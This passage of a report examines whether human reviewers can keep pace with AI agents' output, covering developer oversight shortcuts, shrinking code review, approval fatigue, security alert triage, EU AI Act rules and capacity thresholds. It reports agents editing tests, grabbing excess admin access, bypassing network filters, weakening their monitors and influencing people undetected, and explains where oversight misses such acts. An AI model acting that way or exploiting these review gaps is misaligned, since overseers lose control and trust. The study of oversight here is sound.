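A single incident also cannot provide an error rate for analysis agents. The investigators reported the mistakes they found, but nobody read the same trajectories in full without AI, so there is nothing to compare the results with. The controlled tests of AI investigators provide such a comparison for one other incident, though with a different task and shorter reports. A company that wanted to measure how often analysis agents mislead its reviewers would have to test the agents on records that people had already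 read carefully. This is practical for short trajectories, but a person would need 100 hours to read a single trajectory of the length assumed here.

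## Human review in working organisations

The investigators of the July attack had no other work during their six days at OpenAI. Most people who review AI output do it alongside other work and decide for themselves how closely to look. Researchers can observe how often these people review, what they skip and how long they take. They can rarely tell what share of anomalies the reviewers catch, because the total number is usually unknown.

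### Developers who oversee coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews held in July and August 2025 with 17 software developers. Twelve used coding agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part.

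The developers began overseeing the agent before it started the task. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, then drafted a plan with it and divided the task into small parts. They did this partly to have less to review later. They did most of their checking after the agent had finished.

That checking was hard because the developers had not written the code and understood it only superficially. One spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. The developers also felt they had to review everything again whenever an agent corrected a mistake, because the agent might have changed something else, so a 15-minute review repeated over four rounds would take an hour.

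They coped by taking four shortcuts. The last column of the table gives a way in which each could let an anomaly through.

| Shortcut | Reason for using it | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | A plan is much quicker to read than the code | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Test results are short and point to problems | The tests miss the defect, or the agent has changed them |
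| Skim the code and the agent's explanations | There is too much to read | A small harmful change looks like everything around it |
| Trust the agent in an unfamiliar language or library | The developer lacks the knowledge to check | Nobody in the process can recognise the mistake |

One developer also gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness if the models share blind spots.

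The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to inspect. That seems fair, but the reliance on tests is risky. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who knew that the supplied tests were basic still fixed only 39% of the defects those tests missed. One interviewed developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee good tests. This might work for ordinary faults, but it would not expose an agent that passes every test and also copies a password somewhere it shouldn't.

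Developers adjusted their review effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Others let agents work on prototypes with almost no restrictions. This is a sensible way to divide effort as long as the prototypes are never turned into products.

The study shows which shortcuts developers take, but 17 interviews cannot show how common they are. The researchers also did not check the code for missed errors. The participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, and developers who delegate a day's work at a time would have more reason to take shortcuts.

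### Review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how rising output affected review at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

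The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines. Because more developers were contributing too, the company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold.

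The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The table combines the reported shares with the growth in volume, scaled to 100 pull requests at the start. The numbers are approximate because the shares and the volume may not start in exactly the same period.

| Pull requests | Share at the start | Share in April 2026 | Number at the start | Number in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
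| All | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer can read code carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. But if reviewers had read the extra code as carefully as before, they would probably have commented more, unless the code had become much better.

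The decline in review affected the company's code as a whole, and reviewers did not give AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

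Despite this, the usual signs of trouble barely moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is. It does not show that review remained thorough, because the share of changes that people revert is roughly the product of three quantities:

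share defective × share of defects that pass review × share of those that someone later notices and undoes.

Suppose 2% of changes are defective. At first, review stops half of these, and people later notice and undo 40% of the rest. They revert 0.4% of all changes, and defects remain in 0.6%. Later, review stops only a fifth of the defects, and people know the code less well, so they notice and undo only 25% of the rest. They still revert 0.4% of changes, but undetected defects now remain in 1.2%. If there are also 3.1 times as many changes, the number of undetected defects is 6.2 times as high.

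A flat revert rate would also appear if AI reviewers caught everything that people used to catch. The company's data cannot show which of the two explanations is correct, but an audit could. Experts would take random samples of changes merged before and after the increase and review them with ample time. A search for defects might still miss the anomalies that matter most to a monitoring team, because an agent can break a rule and still produce working code that nobody has a reason to revert.

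This company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its engineers' use of coding tools, so the shift may have been faster than elsewhere. Public software projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human comments per line of code had fallen as output rose in leading open-source AI projects. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that run fleets of automated agents. AI-assisted pull requests also tended to receive less review overall, but that difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI in open-source projects had no outside review or comment. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with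 less scrutiny than core members did, though their work presumably needs the most checking.

Staff at AI companies describe similar habits. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Agents that stop for people

A company can also protect review capacity by giving its agents less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of 306 valid survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or a pilot. In 68% of these systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on human evaluation.

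Respondents could skip questions, so the first percentage comes from 60 answers and the second, 74%, from only 31, although the survey covered 86 systems. With 31 answers, sampling error alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample was also not random, since it came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events. Respondents could name several evaluation methods, and 52% used a language model as a judge. The 74% therefore shows that human evaluation was common, but is weaker evidence that it was the main method.

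Teams described in interviews how the short runs worked, and 16 of the 20 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. In one system, the agent helped clinicians get insurance approval by checking the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. In another, agents could write bug reports for engineers but could not change the live software. Some teams had a model score its confidence in each answer, then sent the doubtful answers to experts and had people review a random sample of the confident ones.

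Such limits keep each review short, but they are impractical for large numbers of long runs. An agent that stops every ten steps would interrupt someone 500 times in a run of 5,000 steps. If the agents on Anthropic's internal platform had stopped after every ten of their roughly one billion decisions in August 2026, people would have had to respond about 100 million times, which would take almost 280,000 hours at ten seconds a response. The survey describes a practice that suited the agents of 2025, and companies abandon it as they let agents run for hours.

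### What approval prompts show

Coding agents often ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

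A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are not paying attention. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%. To test reviewers' attention, someone has to show them a prompt they should refuse.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on a coding project in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic offers as a replacement for the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

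The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that the classifier does better. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful to change the conclusion. The decline during a session also suggests that each harmless prompt makes the next approval more automatic.

The published counts also show how much human approval would add to the classifier.

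| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused just 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, well below their overall refusal rate, so these commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

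Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which method to use, a model graded the harm, and both groups excluded unflagged sessions.

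Many users had already reduced the number of permission prompts themselves. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

Whether reviewing less is neglect depends on what people do with the attention they save. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also approved more sessions in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the share of fully auto-approved sessions at about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people stepping in when something needs correcting instead of approving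 every action. The Decoder is more critical, saying that users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The figures are consistent with both interpretations because they do not show why people interrupted. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more to correct.

Other evidence suggests that people do redirect their attention. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A developer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, lets the classifier handle all his coding but checks the agent's reviews of other people's work himself. The developers in the Microsoft study also put their effort into plans and finished code.

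Reviewing plans and results instead of individual commands is probably an improvement, since people stopped so few commands at the prompts. But it mainly helps users check whether they are getting what they asked for. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent that needed read-only access to billing data tried to take a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch between the request and the action. A person checking only the plan and the result could easily have missed it, since the plan could have looked reasonable and the result correct.

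### Security operations centres

Security operations centres, which watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, have dealt with long alert queues for decades. They are the closest existing equivalent to a team that reviews AI monitoring alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres and interviewed 21. Participants confirmed that false alarms were very common, and said that validating them was tedious and could make analysts less sensitive to alarms.

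However, many of the alarms that analysts dismissed were technically correct. The tool had detected the behaviour it was designed to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running an unusual but authorised program. The researchers call these alarms benign triggers. An alarm about the edited test in the coding example could be one of them. The monitor would have correctly detected that the agent changed the test, but the reviewer would close the case because the agent had permission.

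The distinction affects what a company should fix. A more accurate detector can remove alarms about things that never happened, but removing benign triggers requires giving the system information about what the organisation allows. If the system lacks this information, a company could spend heavily on a better detector and still leave its reviewers with about as many alerts to check.

Information about an alert's context can save reviewers a lot of work. In *NoDoze*, Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019) ranked security alerts by how unusual the surrounding chain of events was, using records of which programs had started others and which files they had accessed. They estimated that this would cut false alarms by 84% and save analysts more than 90 hours a week at the organisation where they tested it.

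Security monitoring and AI monitoring share the same main difficulty, which is that real incidents are rare and each alert requires local knowledge. But a security analyst has to infer an outsider's aims from the traces they leave, whereas a company that runs an AI agent has the agent's instructions and often its reasoning text, and can stop the agent or run it again under the same conditions. On the other hand, security teams share descriptions of known attacks across thousands of organisations, while AI companies have published little about their own alerts. An intruder also usually has no legitimate reason to be on the network, whereas an agent that breaks a rule may be using access the company gave it, while doing useful work.

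### Content moderation

Social media companies review content on a far larger scale. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018), Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company's teams reviewed more than two million items a day and, depending on the type of content, made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. At that rate, they would have made at least 200,000 mistakes a day. Facebook's figures are self-reported, but AI companies have published less about their own reviewers.

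In spring 2020 the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers out of the office, so the company let automated systems remove more videos without human review. According to its transparency reports, YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Appeals roughly doubled to about 325,000, and YouTube reversed about 50% of the appealed removals, up from about 25% in the previous quarter. With fewer people to judge uncertain cases, the company had chosen to accept more wrongful removals so that it would miss less harmful content. An AI company that loses reviewers could make a similar choice by pausing agents whenever a monitor's result is uncertain.

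Moderation also offers a way to measure what reviewers and automated systems miss. YouTube takes a random sample of views and has people check the videos, whether or not anyone flagged them. For the last quarter of 2020, it estimated that 0.16% to 0.18% of views were of videos that broke its rules.

AI companies could copy the method, but it would take much more reviewer time. At YouTube's rate, a sample of 10,000 views would contain about 17 violations, and a person can judge many videos quickly against written rules. Reading 10,000 trajectories at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. At the base rate in the worked example, those trajectories would contain about one anomaly.

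Moderators also get help from the public. Viewers report videos that the automated systems missed, and creators appeal against wrongful removals, so both kinds of error leave some evidence. With AI agents, a user will probably complain if a monitor wrongly stops their agent, but a missed anomaly may go unreported because few people read a trajectory that raised no alarm.

### Anomalies that nobody found

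An observer in an organisation can see that reviewers comment less, approve more or skip certain records, but cannot see what they overlooked. An organisation with excellent review may look the same as one whose reviewers notice nothing, because both report few incidents.

Researchers who study agents' records face part of the same problem. Wang and colleagues chose runs that had already failed, so their sample would have missed any run in which an agent broke a rule but completed its task. They also left out seven records longer than 200,000 characters (roughly 50,000 tokens) because, in their view, no reader, "human or model", can get through one in a single pass. Many of the trajectories from the July attack ran to millions of tokens.

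A company might try to estimate the number of undiscovered anomalies by comparing two reviewers. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If one reviewer finds n₁ anomalies, another finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

If one reviewer finds 20 anomalies, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The method assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an anomaly doesn't depend on whether the other found it. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of anomaly, the method underestimates how many they have missed.

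Anthropic's approval experiment shows how large the error can be. The classifier stopped 937 dangerous commands and the testers stopped 143, including 137 that the classifier also stopped. These figures give an estimated total of 978. Together, the classifier and testers stopped 943, which implies that about 35 got past both. The true number was 110, which Anthropic could count only because every session contained a planted command.

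## Rules and proposals for limited review capacity

An organisation can follow rules for human review even if it cannot count the anomalies its reviewers miss. The EU's AI Act contains some of the best-known rules, which apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose and on how an organisation actually uses it. A company's internal coding agent would therefore probably fall outside these rules, however many alerts it produced.

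### What EU law requires

Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop AI systems. Their central duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, is to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely.

The system's design must also help the reviewer stay aware of automation bias. This is a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how the system's design and the working context cause the bias. It also says the duty to support awareness is difficult to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the organisation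 using the system decides how many cases a reviewer gets each day.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems, called deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP reports that teams often present an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

Neither article specifies how many reviewers a given volume of cases requires. A regulator could argue that one person facing 10,000 alerts a day lacks the "necessary support" or cannot oversee the system effectively. A deployer could reply that the third paragraph of activeMind.legal's *Article 26* preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

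The closest thing to a staffing rule is Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In the text published by the data protection firm DATUREX, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt. The reviewers' work grows with the number of identifications, and a deployer with too few reviewers has to wait before acting. But the rule sets no minimum time for each check, so reviewers could comply by approving quickly.

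The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

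The law therefore leaves organisations to work out how to match review to volume. Researchers have proposed limiting the cases that enter review, automating most of the reviewing, giving agents less to do that needs review, and not relying on human oversight until someone has tested it. An organisation could combine all four, but there is little evidence of how they would work in operation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

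### Limiting the flow into review

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Hiroki Naito calculates how long extra review capacity can postpone an overload. Suppose that the review workload grows by a fraction g each year, and that a team has s times the capacity it currently needs. If the team's capacity stays fixed, the workload overtakes it after

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years.

If the workload grows 30% a year, a team with twice the capacity it needs has 2.6 years before it is overloaded. Each further doubling of the team adds 2.6 years, whereas halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining. A team with four times the capacity it needs has 5.3 years at 30% growth and 9.9 years at 15%. Adding the same number of reviewers every year postpones the overload but doesn't prevent it, because the team would have to grow by the same percentage as the workload.

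Naito proposes limiting each person's submissions and capping reviewers' total hours, for example at 100 a week for a whole office. A score based on countable features, such as a document's length, would estimate how much work each submission will create. People who exceed the normal limits would have to spend some of their own time before their submission enters the queue. Because the cap applies to hours actually worked, an unexpectedly difficult case would lengthen the queue without overloading the reviewers. Managers can see a longer queue but may not notice when reviewers start to skim.

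In a simulation, this design postponed overload longer than stronger review alone in 91% of runs, with a median gain of three years. But Naito assumed the parameters, and the design lost its advantage in most runs if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years. The limits also delay or exclude useful work. By the tenth year of the median run, half of the demand exceeded capacity even with the full design, compared with 82% with stronger review alone.

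Naito designed the system for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work. A company that runs its own agents can start fewer of them, but it benefits from their output and will be tempted to raise the limit whenever the queue delays a project. An AI provider with millions of outside users is more like a patent office, since it does not choose how much work arrives.

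### AI reviewers with human auditors

A company could instead let the number of cases grow, have AI systems judge nearly all of them, and have people audit a sample of those judgments. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they look for patterns across many outputs and redesign the system. Auditing only a sample would move most human work from real-time to systemic oversight.

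The best argument for it is that the number of random checks needed barely depends on how many decisions the AI reviewer has made. If n random checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so 300 such checks give a limit of about 1% whether the AI reviewer has made 10,000 dismissals or 10 million. The extra computing may also be manageable. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that one set of Anthropic's safety classifiers once needed 23% extra computing and now needs only about 1%. A cheap first check screens every exchange, and only the few that look risky get a more expensive analysis.

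Naito objects that the AI reviewer can also be wrong, so a person who relies on it without checking it certifies work that nobody has reviewed. Auditing a sample partly answers this, because it measures how often the AI reviewer is wrong. But a low error rate can still mean many errors. If auditors check n of N dismissed cases and find no mistakes, the total number of wrong dismissals could still be as high as about

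3N / n.

If N grows tenfold, auditors must check ten times as many cases to keep this upper limit the same. Auditing therefore removes the bottleneck only if people accept that the number of missed anomalies may grow with use. Naito rejects such growth in fields where a single error can cause severe harm. If the number of cases triples while the error rate halves, the number of errors rises by half. Supporters of automated review can reply that overloaded people might miss even more. This is a fair reply, but a company would have to test its reviewers and its AI system on the same cases to find out whether it is true.

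Auditors who see only an occasional sample may lose their skill at judging cases, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a proportion of decisions for people. These decisions also provide training data for the AI reviewer, but making them takes up some of the time that automation was meant to save.

### Giving agents less that needs review

Narrow permissions can prevent harm even when nobody notices an anomaly. An agent with no access to a database cannot delete it, however reasonable its explanation sounds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reducing an agent's authority each time another agent hands it a task, and rechecking its authorisation before every privileged action. It also suggests time limits on agents, so that helper agents do not keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

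Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose matching an agent's freedom to the risk of each action. Low-risk actions would run automatically, medium-risk actions would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk actions would need verification through an independent channel. If software could safely block or undo the actions behind 90% of the alerts in the worked example, the company would need about 42 reviewers instead of 420.

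The medium-risk level is the weakest part of this proposal because it relies on people to refuse bad requests. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Kasneci and Kasneci propose showing reviewers structured evidence with each request, which might help, but nobody has tested whether it would help enough.

Srikumar and Nguyen object more generally that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted. Tight restrictions also limit what an agent can do, so they suit routine procedures better than open-ended research, where the agent may need tools that nobody listed in advance. An agent that lacks a permission may also ask another agent that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as legitimate. The company therefore has to consider what its agents can do together.

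Relying on reversible actions has limits too. In March 2026 an agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours. An administrator can withdraw access to a file, but people may have already read it. Even when software can undo an action completely, the action may be evidence of a wider problem. If an agent repeatedly tries to weaken its own monitor, restoring the monitor each time prevents immediate harm but doesn't fix the cause. A company should therefore still have people review a sample of the actions its software blocks or reverses.

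Despite these limits, narrow permissions are probably the best place to start when the task is predictable, because they reduce the review work before a monitor has to judge anything. They help much less when an agent misuses access it needs for its job.

### Oversight that nobody has tested

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can make a system more dangerous by creating false confidence. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies call for, and that the policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He proposed requiring a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject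 the agency's proposal.

Kasneci and Kasneci list "fictional human oversight" as a neglected risk. They warn that an organisation can keep a person in the process who lacks the time, evidence or authority to challenge the AI system. Their perspective paper gives no estimate of how often this happens.

An untested oversight requirement can still be useful. It can give a reviewer grounds to demand training and the power to stop a system, and even a poor reviewer catches some errors. But the requirement can also get her blamed for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing. Requiring tests would address this, provided the organisation doesn't choose only easy cases.

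A dispute about a Google DeepMind safety case shows why untested oversight matters. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm within a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to cause such harm.

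Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged this reasoning in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, what they could approve, how quickly they could intervene or how they could shut the model down. Barrett and colleagues also gave examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

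They also doubted that people could oversee AI systems as well as they oversee employees. AI systems work faster, may produce more than people can realistically review, and can repeat the same mistake across many copies. In DeepMind's tests, models influenced people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. If AI systems help write the monitors and logging software later used to oversee them, the oversight is no longer independent.

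DeepMind had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses. The criticism shows that the company had not established that its oversight was effective, though the oversight may still have worked. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment. They also gave no measurements to support their claim that review capacity is unlikely to keep pace with AI output.

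### Capacity thresholds

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, makes a more practical proposal. An organisation sets the largest workload a reviewer can sustain in a given period at each level of risk, then tracks six quantities. For each quantity, the table gives a change that may be a warning sign and a harmless explanation for that change.

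| Quantity | Possible warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of cases in the approval queue | Rises because cases arrive faster than people can review them | A few difficult cases are waiting for a specialist |
| Approvals per hour | Rise because reviewers are rushing | Cases have become simpler |
| Time spent on each case | Falls because reviewers are skimming | Summaries have improved |
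| Escalation rate | Falls because reviewers have stopped passing on doubtful cases | Reviewers have gained experience |
| Override rate, the share of AI decisions that people reverse | Falls because reviewers defer to the system | The system makes fewer mistakes |
| Detection rate for planted errors | Falls because reviewers miss more | The latest planted errors are harder |

The detection rate for planted errors is the most direct measure of review quality, because the organisation knows the right answers. The other quantities are easier to collect, and managers can use them to decide when to investigate.

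If the workload exceeds the limit, the organisation must reduce the workload or add reviewers. The framework doesn't give numerical limits, so this example uses invented ones. A company has ten reviewers with six productive hours each. It budgets 48 of their 60 hours and keeps the rest free for bursts. High-risk cases take 30 minutes, medium-risk cases take 10, and software handles the low-risk ones. The company then launches a new group of agents.

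| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk cases per day | 60 (30 hours) | 60 (30 hours) |
| Medium-risk cases per day | 90 (15 hours) | 180 (30 hours) |
| Total workload | 45 hours | 60 hours |
| Compared with the 48-hour budget | 3 hours below | 12 hours above |

After the launch, the reviewers have no spare time, so any burst or slow case creates a backlog that they cannot clear. The framework gives the company three ways to return to its budget:

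- It can slow all its agents by 20%, which reduces the workload from 60 hours to 48.
- It can pause low-priority agents that together produce 72 medium-risk cases a day, which saves 12 hours.
- It can add three reviewers, each of whom provides 4.8 hours within the budget.

Slowing the agents reduces reviewers' work only if the agents produce fewer cases each day, not if they just wait longer for approval of the same number. Recruiting and training reviewers may take months, so the company would probably have to slow or pause agents first.

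The company also needs to check that its 48-hour budget is realistic. Suppose it plants 20 errors a week and expects reviewers to catch 80% of them. A team performing at that level would, by chance, catch 14 or fewer in about one week in five, but 12 or fewer in only about one week in 30. Setting the alarm at 12 instead of 14 would therefore cause far fewer false alarms, but it would be slower to detect a small decline. If the detection rate falls while the workload is within budget, the budget may be too high.

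Naito suggests setting such limits from an organisation's own records. Managers would plot daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, then keep the workload below the level at which errors start to rise. This is sensible, but the records include only the errors that somebody eventually found, so planting known errors would help managers estimate how many reviewers miss.

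The rule also needs someone who can enforce it. If the manager responsible for the agents' output can waive the limit, she will be under the most pressure to do so when the reviewers are busiest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes giving reviewers the authority to stop agents.

### Supporting the people who oversee agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who oversee AI agents. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve plans that sound fluent and confident, developers use those approvals in training, and the model learns to produce more plans that are easy to approve.

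Their proposals fall into six categories:

- **Strategic friction** makes people think before they approve, for example by asking what evidence would change their mind.
- **Decision design** reserves human attention for actions that need it and groups related actions for review.
- **Behavioural monitoring** looks for signs of declining attention, such as shorter reviews of increasingly complex work.
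- **Training** includes regular practice at the underlying task without AI.
- **Workload and scheduling** covers breaks, rotation and shifts.
- **Role design** keeps people from approving work they benefit from and removes targets that reward speed over scrutiny.

Many of these measures use review capacity. If friction adds three minutes to a 15-minute review, the team in the worked example would have to grow from about 420 people to 505. Training and breaks also take people away from the queue. A company could recover some of the time through decision design, such as automatic checks and tighter limits on what agents may do without approval. It makes sense to introduce those measures first and save the extra friction for decisions that could cause serious harm.

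Behavioural monitoring has a different drawback because it is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use the data to judge employees' performance, and reviewers who know they are being timed could leave a case open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest responding to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or retraining, which would give reviewers less reason to hide a decline in their performance.

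People may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas a person using an agent has to authorise actions while it carries out a long plan. The researchers agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that no display can fix an excessive workload or give a reviewer expertise she lacks. Their proposals draw on research about automation and human attention, but the paper does not test them as a programme for people who oversee AI agents.

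### Pausing when oversight falls short

If a company cannot reduce the workload or find more reviewers in time, it can stop the agents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company halted some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks in August. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests.

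In September, OpenAI also paused any training, evaluation or other use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to an agent that got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

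Neither company appears to have named a shortage of human reviewers as a reason, and the public accounts focus on incidents and safeguards. Even before the July attack, poor judgment and communication seem to have mattered more than a lack of reviewer hours. The clearest link between a pause and review time is OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out an urgent alert.

A pause lets reviewers catch up but doesn't increase their long-term capacity. In ten working days, the 420 reviewers in the worked example could clear about 100,000 waiting alerts. If the company then restarted the same agents with the same monitor, the backlog would return. A pause for lack of review capacity therefore needs conditions for restarting, such as a workload below the limit and an acceptable detection rate for planted errors.

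Pausing is expensive, and a company may fear that competitors will continue. But unlike more selective measures, a pause doesn't require the company to know which agents are dangerous before it acts. Capacity thresholds could make full pauses less common by requiring smaller reductions earlier.

### Paying for review and checking it from outside

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users. The AI Act requires deployers to provide the overseers, but the provider's design strongly affects how much work those people have. A provider that sells a system with many false alarms saves on engineering, while its customers pay for the extra reviews. Srikumar and Nguyen say that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently determine what companies monitor.

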